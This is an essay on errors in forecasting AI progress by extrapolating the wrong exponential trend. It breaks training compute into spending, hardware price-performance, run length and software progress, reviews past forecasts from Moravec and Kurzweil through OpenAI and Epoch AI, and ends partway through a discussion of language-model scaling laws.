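# Forecasting errors from extrapolating the wrong exponential trend in AI progress

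## The sources of growth behind AI progress

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often take a quantity that has grown by a roughly constant factor each year, such as the amount of computation that goes into the largest models, and assume that it will keep growing at that rate. This exponential growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which makes it easy to project and trust. AI progress, however, depends on several exponential trends at once. Computation has become cheaper, developers spend more on it, training runs last longer, datasets have grown, and better methods have cut the computation needed for a given result. These trends have different causes and limits. A forecaster who projects one trend when another drove most of the progress, or who projects their combined growth without asking which trends can continue, may miss a date by years or decades even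 with accurate data.

### Training compute and its parts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. The unit is the FLOP, a single such operation. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field, the training compute of leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. The amount in any one run depends on how much the developer spends on computing hardware per day, how many FLOP a dollar buys, and how many days the run lasts:

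training compute = spending rate × FLOP per dollar × run length

The same relation holds for yearly growth, where "growth" means the factor by which a quantity multiplies in a year:

growth in training compute = growth in spending rate × growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in run length

This identity is true by arithmetic, regardless of any discovery about AI. Forecasters make mistakes when they assign values to its terms.

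FLOP per dollar measures hardware price-performance. People often use Moore's law as a stand-in for it, but Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay on forecasting, points out that a transistor count measures neither speed nor cost directly. The difference mattered a good deal for AI because the field moved from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, which carry out many operations in parallel, and performance rose faster than transistor counts alone would suggest. Anyone who subtracts Moore's law from the growth in training compute and attributes the rest to bigger budgets therefore mistakes gains from the change of chip for increased spending.

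Growth in spending is easy to misread because "spending" can mean the total cost of a training run or the rate at which money is spent during it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of a leading run, counting energy and the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, had grown 2.4× a year since 2016. That cost already reflects the run's length, so multiplying its growth by the growth in run length would count run length twice. Dividing it by the 1.2× yearly growth in training times gives about 2× a year for the spending rate. When Cottier and colleagues instead estimated the purchase price of the hardware behind each run, they got 2.5× a year, and they attributed the discrepancy to the different models in the two samples. The gap between 2× and 2.5× a year compounds to a factor of nine over ten years.

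Forecasters most easily overlook growth in the length of training runs, which has a limit that can be estimated. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. It argued that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods and still finish ahead. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) had already forecast that training compute would grow about 3.5× a year instead of the 4.5× then on record, partly because runs would stop getting longer. The lower figure is the product of growth in spending (2.6×) and growth in FLOP per dollar (1.35×).

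### Software progress and effective compute

Better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. The rate of software progress is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. Many sources call this "algorithmic progress", but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that term something of a misnomer, because better training data also reduces the compute needed. Estimates commonly range from 3× to 10× a year, with very wide margins of error.

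Effective compute combines the two kinds of gain:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gained from software since a base year

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early estimate of growth in effective compute at OpenAI. The largest training runs of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012. Over the same years, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They interpreted this as how much a developer would have to scale up 2012 methods, using more compute, parameters and data, to match the models of 2018. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

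Data is counted here under compute and software progress rather than as a separate factor, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it beside compute and algorithms as a driver of progress and estimates that training datasets grow 2.5× a year. A language model's training compute is roughly six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the number of data points in its training set. A larger dataset therefore already raises training compute, and multiplying by dataset growth again would double count it. Better data appears as software progress. Some data fits neither category well. A Redwood Research author observes that a developer can buy data, or pay people to build practice environments for a model, and keep accumulating both for as long as the money lasts. In this respect, such purchases are more like chips than ideas. If a forecaster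 counts them as software progress, a trend that depends on budgets will look like one that depends on research.

The formula for effective compute is also less certain than the one for training compute. Training compute is dollars times FLOP per dollar by definition, but whether efficiency gains multiply is an empirical question. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured a series of improvements one at a time and found that the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, while all of them together delivered 7.9×. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the usual product is the wrong model, because software progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs. In the extreme case, a leap in algorithms brings only limited gains in capability until a developer has the training compute to exploit it. The paper also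 raises the counterargument that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up, and that on a fixed budget they might look for and find others. Effective compute is adequate for adding up past growth, but needs more care as a guide to what happens when one factor stops growing and the others continue.

### How the factors combine

Growth factors multiply, so if a budget doubles and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute, the developer gets three times the compute. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, since log(a × b) = log a + log b, so a forecaster can add up orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and calculate each input's share of the growth. Epoch AI did this for leading models since 2018, using the number of chips instead of dollars. The number of chips grew 1.69× a year, training time 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. In logarithms,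 the number of chips accounted for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

An example with invented round figures shows how such shares affect a forecast date. Suppose that spending grows 2.5× a year, price-performance 1.4× and software 3×, while run length stays constant. Effective compute then grows 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5× a year, and a 10,000-fold gain takes log 10,000 divided by log 10.5, or about 3.9 years. If spending instead stays at its present level, the yearly factor drops to 4.2 and the same gain takes 6.4 years. Without software progress, both times would be far longer.

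| Years to a 10,000-fold gain (illustrative) | Spending grows 2.5× a year | Spending stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves 3× a year | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| No software progress | 7.4 | 27 |

A forecaster who sees only the total growth rate, 10.5× a year, cannot tell which component is about to stall. The gain will take 4.6 years if it is hardware, 6.4 if it is spending, and 7.4 if it is software, but the chart is identical in all three cases until the break, however carefully the line is fitted. To tell the cases apart, the forecaster has to know what makes up the total and why each part has been growing.

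In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a real projection of the same form. They multiply 1.5× for hardware, 2.5× for investment and 3× for algorithms, round the resulting 11.25× down to 10×, and note that a decade of growth at this rate would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold. For readers who doubt that investment can keep up, they also calculate that, without investment growth, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would still fall at least 4× a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. The two results measure slightly different things, but the 10,000-fold gap between them shows roughly how much of the larger figure depends on investment growth.

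### Five errors

Most failures of extrapolation in this field belong to one of five kinds, and a single forecast can commit several.

1. Projecting a series that does not drive capability. The forecaster extends a quantity that rose alongside AI progress, such as transistor counts, while something else did the work.
2. Projecting a total whose main component cannot last. The combined trend fits the past well, but most of its growth came from an input with a ceiling, as budgets and run lengths have.
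3. Omitting an input. A forecast that counts chips and money but no software progress will place a milestone too late.
4. Treating an unexplained remainder as an independent cause. The forecaster subtracts the known inputs from total progress, calls what is left "algorithms", and assumes that it would carry on by itself if the known inputs stopped.
5. Assuming a fixed link from inputs to capability. A tenfold increase in effective compute brought a certain gain in the past, and the forecaster expects the same gain from the next tenfold increase, at a scale or with methods for which nobody has measured it.

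### Why the inputs are hard to separate

To avoid these errors, a forecaster needs to know how much each input contributed, which is hard to infer from past data because the inputs grew together. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to some 230 language models. They list as a limitation that developers introduced better algorithms and larger scale at the same time, which makes the two contributions difficult to separate.

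In another invented case, a capability score rises one point a year while training compute rises by half an order of magnitude a year. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth one point, compute explains half of the progress and software the other half. If it is worth two points, compute explains all of the progress, and if it is worth half a point, only a quarter. All three accounts fit the record perfectly, and another ten years of the same parallel growth would not help to choose between them. But if compute stopped growing, progress would fall to half its old pace under the first account, stop under the second, and fall to three quarters of its old pace under the third.

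Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, put the subtraction into a formula. With all growth rates in logarithms,

software progress = (growth in capability ÷ return to compute) − growth in training compute

where the return to compute is the gain in capability from extra training compute when the software stays the same. In the invented case the three possible returns imply software progress of about 3× a year, none, and 32× a year. Everything hangs on one number that the historical trend does not supply. Whitfill and colleagues looked for it in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same methods. For capability they used the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They arrived at software progress of 3.5×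 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×.

A natural remedy is to compare developers who used different amounts of data or compute in the same year. But developers choose those amounts, and they choose them knowing how good their own methods are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, derived what this does to an estimate of the return to data:

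estimated return = true return × (1 + covariance ÷ leftover variance)

The covariance is between the logarithm of a developer's dataset size and the part of its software quality that the analyst cannot see. The leftover variance is the variation in dataset size after removing the common trend over time. When all developers scale up at the same pace, this variance is small, and dividing by it turns even a small covariance into a large error. The direction of the error is also unclear, because a developer with excellent methods may have the most data or may lead the market without needing as much. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% under a moderate positive correlation and 93% under an equally strong negative one, though he warns against taking the exact sizes seriously. He recommends experiments in which researchers set compute and methods independently,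 or a search for events that changed how much compute developers used without changing how good their algorithms were.

Even if past growth could be divided perfectly among its inputs, one difficulty would remain, because the inputs affect each other. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this R&D compute is the bottleneck. Under that assumption, software progress, measured in logarithms, is proportional to the growth of R&D compute, so halving the growth of all compute also halves the growth of capability. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. If researchers' labour also contributes and keeps growing as before, the slowdown shrinks only slightly, from 50% to about 45%. In the 10,000-fold example, if flat spending holds back experiments as well as training runs, software progress falls from 3× a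 year to about 1.3×, and the wait grows from 6.4 years to nearly 15.

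## 1988 to 2022: hardware prices and research budgets

Before anyone tracked the training compute of AI systems, the falling price of computers was the natural trend to project. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, each estimated how fast a human brain computes, chose a price at which a machine of that speed would be affordable, and extended the price trend to find when such a machine would reach that price. This method assumes a fixed budget. In 2018 OpenAI published figures on training compute, which had grown many times faster than computer prices had fallen, because developers were spending more. Some readers then made the opposite mistake of expecting budgets to keep growing at that pace.

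### Brain-scale computing for $1,000

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate on the retina because researchers understood its computations unusually well. He estimated that it detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so a computer would need to run 1,000 million instructions per second (1,000 MIPS) to match the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

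Moravec used chess to support his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined positions as fast as a general-purpose computer running at about 3 million MIPS could. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured the fraction, so the comparison gives the estimate little support.

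Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by counting neurons and arrived at 10¹³ operations a second. His essay *The Universal Robot* equates this with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec explained that he later switched from neuron counts to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones.

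Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's later figure, and still expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected the same power to cost one cent by about 2037. A 100,000-fold fall in 14 years means prices halve every ten months. He had written earlier in Scientific American that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the article.

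| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | $10 million | before 2010 |
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | 10¹³ | $1,000 | by 2030 |
| Moravec (1998) | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | about 2023 |
| Kurzweil, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | 10¹⁶ | one cent | about 2037 |

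Moravec's forecasts of hardware prices have aged well. Grace (2015) compared his curve with market prices and found that a billion operations per second cost about $3, where the extrapolation implied about $1. Around 2020, $10,000 bought roughly 10¹⁴ operations per second. That was a factor of ten short of the target Moravec set in 1998, with up to a decade to go, and a factor of a thousand short of Kurzweil's, with three years to go. Recent hardware has typically improved by 1.4× a year, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement takes about 20 years. Kurzweil had expected the rate of improvement to keep increasing, but it stopped increasing.

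### How a budget moves the hardware date

If the price of computing halves every *T* years, a budget *B* times as large brings the date forward by

years gained = *T* × log₂ *B*

In *Mind Children*, Moravec gives one date for a $10 million machine and another, 20 years later, for a $1,000 machine. The first machine costs 10,000 times as much as the second, a difference of 13.3 halvings, so his dates imply that hardware prices halve every 18 months. The choice of budget matters more when hardware improves more slowly. Moravec's 1998 article compares a $20 million supercomputer with a $1,000 machine. That price difference amounts to 14 years if prices halve every year, as he believed they then did, and more than 50 years if they halve every 3.7 years, which is closer to the pace of the 2010s.

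His forecasts changed with how much money he thought society would spend. In 1974 he estimated that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he no longer expected an Apollo programme for AI and assumed an effort like that of the weapons laboratories, which put the machine about 20 years off. By the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer seemed unlikely to him, so he based his forecast on cheap computers and moved the date to the 2020s. He had also raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, but at an 18-month halving time that accounts for only five years of the delay.

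Moravec's forecast for the expensive machine came true early. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second, his 1988 estimate for a whole brain. Moravec recorded this result and noted that supercomputers in that class were not then available for robotics.

In 1998 Moravec saw no reason to use a $20 million computer to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The history of his field also suggested that budgets would not help. Between 1960 and 1990 the general power of computers grew 100,000-fold, but AI researchers' programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because the falling budget per researcher cancelled the gain from cheaper hardware. The pioneers of the 1950s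 had used the largest computers of the day, while their successors used million-dollar machines and then $10,000 workstations. Anyone in 1960 who projected from computer prices alone would have overestimated the computing power available to AI programs by a factor of 100,000, an error in the opposite direction to Moravec's later one.

But Moravec's own article contains a good argument against the $1,000 threshold. He expected manufacturers to train robot software on factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots, and then copy the result into every unit. A developer who can do this weighs the cost of the large computer against the value of all the copies, not against one worker's wage. Chess also gave reason to doubt the threshold. Chess programs ran on far more computing power than the rest of AI because computer companies had lent their best machines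 to chess programmers since 1960 for the publicity.

By 2017 DeepMind had spent on this scale. It trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, on hardware that cost as much as $35 million, according to press figures cited in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). Carey also worked out what estimates of the brain's computing power imply for training, measuring compute in petaflop/s-days (one is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). On the lowest estimate he considered, which he attributed to Moravec, a brain running for 18 years performs about 200 petaflop/s-days. Training AlphaGo Zero to play Go took 1,860, about nine times as many.

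### Early measurements of software progress

Brain-scale hardware was not enough without suitable software. In *The Singularity*, an interview with Edge, Kurzweil acknowledged that the timing of the software was more controversial than that of the hardware. Hardware price curves don't include software progress, which few people tried to measure for a long time.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace compared how much hardware and algorithms had contributed to progress in fields that included chess and Go programs, physics simulation, the factoring of large numbers and machine learning. She concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to explain about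 half of that gain. At those ratios, a forecast based on hardware alone would overestimate the wait by 50% to 100%.

Linear programming is a method for finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a linear programming problem in production planning that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but about one minute with those of 2003. Processors became about 1,000 times faster over that period and algorithms about 43,000 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 43 million.

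Such cases probably overstate the usual rate of software improvement. Grace noted that some of her series, including those for physics simulation and a relative of linear programming, had attracted attention because their software had improved so much. The series also measure how much faster programs became at problems they could already solve, whereas no program in 1988 or 2013 could do what Moravec and Kurzweil were forecasting. The early studies showed that software could matter as much as hardware, but not how much forecasters should allow for software progress. Ajeya Cotra later combined estimates of the brain's computing power with explicit assumptions about both software and spending.

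### "AI and Compute"

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) moved attention from the price of computing to the amount developers used. The researchers estimated the training compute of well-known systems, either by counting the operations in a published design or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the days of training and an assumed utilisation rate, usually 33%. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. From AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, the compute used in the largest runs rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, whereas Moore's law would have given a sevenfold rise. The article originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes and some early replies use.

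OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The article's appendix gives enough detail to check this for individual systems. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips for five or six days. Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 project in which one network designed others, used 800 chips for 28 days.

| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Growth | Share of growth (logarithmic) |
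|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2 | 800 | 400× | 70% |
| Days of training | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1× | 19% |
| Speed of each chip (trillion FLOP per second) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7× | 11% |

Price data lead to a similar conclusion for the full 300,000-fold rise. Carey took two rates from earlier work by AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting. The cost of computing had fallen tenfold every four years over the long run, but only tenfold every twelve years more recently. At those rates, the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew between 2.6× and 18× in the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Larger budgets per run must account for the rest, a factor of between 17,000 and 115,000, or 77% to 92% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Hardware's share may have been a little higher, because AlphaGo Zero ran on Google's own chips for neural networks, and general price series don't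 capture the move to specialized chips. As late as 2021, *Transformative AI and Compute* still described the split between spending and better hardware as unclear.

OpenAI's researchers saw that cost would eventually limit the trend, but they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. The hardware behind the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, companies could divert chips from serving customers to training, and the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. The researchers did not calculate how long the trend could continue before reaching these limits. But Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on proven hardware.

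### How long the money could last

Carey did the missing calculation within two months. It needs a present cost, a ceiling, and the time in which the cost grows tenfold:

years left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log₁₀ (ceiling ÷ present cost)

Compute was growing about tenfold a year, and falling prices offset only a little of that, so Carey had the cost of the largest run rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. A technology company prepared to spend $20 billion, about the whole research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could follow the trend for some 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could follow it for five or six, at a ceiling of $200 billion or 1% of national output, roughly the peak share of the Manhattan Project. New chips that were 1,000 times cheaper to use would add three or four years. This gave him an overall limit of 3.5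 to 10 years, and he called Brockman's five-year forecast bold. (A slip in his footnotes, where he uses the number of years per tenfold rise in compute as though it were the number of tenfold rises per year, makes these periods slightly too long, by less than a tenth.)

The inputs are guesses, but the result barely depends on them because costs grew so quickly. When costs rise tenfold in little more than a year, a cost ceiling that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the estimated end of the trend by little more than a year.

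Carey still considered the trend important. At a median estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second for the brain, 18 years of human thought equal about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would pass within 3.5 years. Other milestones, such as simulating the evolution of nervous systems, would stay out of reach for decades.

Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* questioned the common reading of the figures as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. Garfinkel observed that progress up to 2018 was already known, so if it had taken more compute than people thought, each unit of compute had achieved less. Someone who believed that compute had grown 7× would have credited the period's progress to 0.85 orders of magnitude of growth, when the real number was 5.5. If compute was the sole cause, each order of magnitude contributed less than a sixth of what that person supposed.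 The growth was also less sustainable than people had assumed, because it depended on budgets. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, barring major changes, and noted that rapidly rising research costs are usually a cause for pessimism in other fields, such as drug development.

Garfinkel also described the best reply to his own argument. If human-level AI requires a fixed amount of compute, which might be estimated from the brain, then faster growth in compute reaches that amount sooner, whatever past returns have been. But the reply requires a reliable estimate of the threshold, evidence that developers will reach it before the money runs out, and reason to think that reaching it would be nearly enough to produce human-level AI. He doubted that anyone could establish all three.

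*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser 2022), a January 2022 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, priced the OpenAI trend at Google's rates for renting its chips, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. A training run on the trend line would have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. By October 2024 one run would cost more than the Apollo programme at its yearly peak, about $450 billion in today's terms, and by June 2026 it would cost more than US GDP. If computing per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass US GDP in November 2026 instead, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027.

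Lohn and Musser also found that by the end of 2025 the trend would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even a tenfold error in their count of chips would postpone this by only a year. Another limit was that developers were struggling to split models across thousands of chips without long delays as the chips exchanged results. They thought the trend might already have broken, because GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days instead of the 20,000 expected from the trend.

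### What followed

The trend had ended at about the time OpenAI announced it. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once in the three years since 2018, whereas the trend implied about ten doublings.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled 123 notable systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's analysis. They found that training compute had doubled every 21 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022. For the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, their data gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, which supported OpenAI's measurements. But in late 2015 a few companies, beginning with DeepMind, had started to train models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. Sevilla and colleagues concluded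 that OpenAI's trend line began with ordinary projects and ended with these flagship projects, so a single jump in budgets looked like steady growth. They preferred this reading to a single trend that slowed after 2017, though they were not confident in the division between the two groups of models. The rough costs they collected fit their interpretation well, because flagship budgets did not keep rising after the jump: AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million in 2017, the game-playing system AlphaStar $12 million in 2019 and GPT-3 $4.6 million in 2020.

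The estimates look similar as doubling times and very different after five years.

| Trend in training compute | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 200,000× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all systems, 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | about 1,500× |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest systems, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | about 67× |
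| Rate quoted by Redwood Research in 2025 | 5.5 months | 4.5× | about 1,800× |
| Epoch AI, leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× | about 3,100× |

The growth in the top row was too expensive to sustain. If hardware improves 1.4× a year, the same money buys about 5 times as much computing after five years. A developer who spent $10 million on a run at the start would therefore have to spend about $380 billion on one at the end to reach 200,000×. If the computing used per run grew 4.5× a year instead, the developer would need about $3.4 billion.

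A forecaster in 2022 could also have predicted too little growth. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for the largest systems doubled about every ten months, which projects to 67× growth in five years. They warned that the estimate rested on 16 models and that the slowdown might be noise. The possible causes they suggested were the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret. All of these could change, and in the following years companies found both the money and the chips.

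Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend of 11.5× growth a year had to break, but they drew the wrong conclusions from this. They expected developers to turn partly away from scale, towards more efficient methods and models adapted to particular uses, and they advised governments to prioritize talent over computing power. But their calculation ruled out only the old growth rate, and training compute went on growing about 5× a year. When Epoch AI compiled its list of findings, the largest training run it knew of was that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. Lohn and Musser's trend line, if extended, passes that size in September 2022 and implies a run more than a thousand times larger by July 2025.

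Grok 4 also came close to the 7 million petaflop/s-days of Carey's median estimate for a human childhood. The 2018 trend would have reached that level in 3.5 years, but developers took about seven. OpenAI's article was more accurate on this point than its growth rate suggests. In it, OpenAI advised readers to prepare for systems far beyond those of the day. The training runs it expected arrived some years late, through the means it had named, more chips and a willingness to pay for them.

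Garfinkel's forecast was partly right. Compute growth slowed, but progress did not become underwhelming. GPT-3 used at most about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, yet it could write passable computer code and news articles that people mistook for human work. The two systems used similar amounts of compute but differ greatly in purpose and method, so a chart of the largest training runs is a poor guide to capability.

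### Chips, speed and duration since 2018

Epoch AI later measured directly what Carey had to infer from prices. Its researchers took 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute at the time, and fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. Using more chips accounted for about 40% of the growth in training compute, a smaller share than in the step from AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search. Longer training runs accounted for a third, which was a larger share than in that step.

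These estimates are moderately uncertain, with 80% intervals of 1.50× to 1.91× a year for growth in the number of chips, 1.37× to 1.71× for training time, and 1.36× to 1.48× for chip speed. The three central rates multiply to 3.6×, below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured for training compute, because developers disclosed different details for different models. For models with all three figures, the product is 4.3×, close to the measured rate. Restricting the sample to the five largest models at any time raises the share of compute growth that came from using more chips from 40% to 48%, so the largest models depended more on buying hardware. A fourth factor, the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that developers use, may have grown 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

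Analysts can report either stagnation or steady progress for the same chips, depending on the arithmetic precision at which they measure speed. Lohn and Musser found that the price of a standard 32-bit operation had not fallen since 2017, and that Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5% more of these operations per dollar than its predecessor. Over the same period, Nvidia had made training two to three times faster by letting chips work with shorter, less exact numbers. Epoch AI rates each chip at the precision used in training, so it counts this gain as faster hardware.

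Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 has the most recent spending figures. The cost of training leading models has been rising 3.5× a year, compared with the 2.4× that Cottier and colleagues found for the period from 2016. Performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, though it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2× a year, close to the measured 5× for training compute, even though the two rates cover different periods. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) reaches nearly the same figure for spending as the dashboard, 3.57× a year, by dividing 5× growth in compute by a 1.4× improvement in hardware. Both of these figures include growth in the length of training runs.

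According to the dashboard's figures, training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, and higher spending per run accounts for roughly three quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Cheaper hardware alone would have raised compute about tenfold if the budget per run had stayed constant, as Moravec and Kurzweil assumed.

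## 2020 to 2026: model size and the supply of data

A developer can use the same training compute to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, because compute depends on the product of parameters and training tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word). Between 2020 and 2022 most developers chose large models, and many observers came to treat the number of parameters as a measure of progress. Later research indicated that the same compute was better spent on smaller models trained on more text. Text then became the scarce input, and forecasters began to project the year it would run out.

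### Two rules for dividing a budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a number that expresses how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew. Doubling the number of parameters, for instance, lowered it by about 5%. For a compute budget *C*, they found that the best model size *N* and the best amount of data *D* grow as

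*N* ∝ *C*^0.73 and *D* ∝ *C*^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a 2020 OpenAI paper, concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model, and that "big models may be more important than big data". GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the first GPT had in 2018.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with over 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's. They analysed the results in three ways and got exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Model and dataset should grow about equally. The two rules differ little for a small increase in compute and a great deal for a large one:

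| With 1,000 times more compute | Parameters | Training data | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (0.73 and 0.27) | 155× | 6.5× | fall by a factor of 24 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (0.5 and 0.5) | 32× | 32× | stay the same |

The third of the DeepMind analyses shows where an exponent near 0.5 comes from. It splits the loss into a floor that no model can beat, a penalty for having too few parameters and a penalty for having seen too little text:

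loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

Minimising this for a fixed budget, with *C* = 6*ND*, gives *N* ∝ *C*^(β ÷ (α + β)). If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, α equals β and the exponent is one half. The published fit gave 0.46, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fitting procedure had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded its results too coarsely. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments. The corrected values, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, give an exponent of 0.51, in line with the other two analyses.

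### What tilted the line

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the discrepancy on the learning rate, a plausible explanation that turned out to account for little of the gap. The learning rate sets how much a model changes at each training step, and developers usually lower it during training. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for all models, so short runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then changed one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs on two datasets. They started from Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88. (The familiar 0.73 includes a later correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes per step.)

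| Experimental set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, approximately reproduced | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Instead, keep the rate constant after warm-up and tune the settings for each model size | 0.50 to 0.52 |

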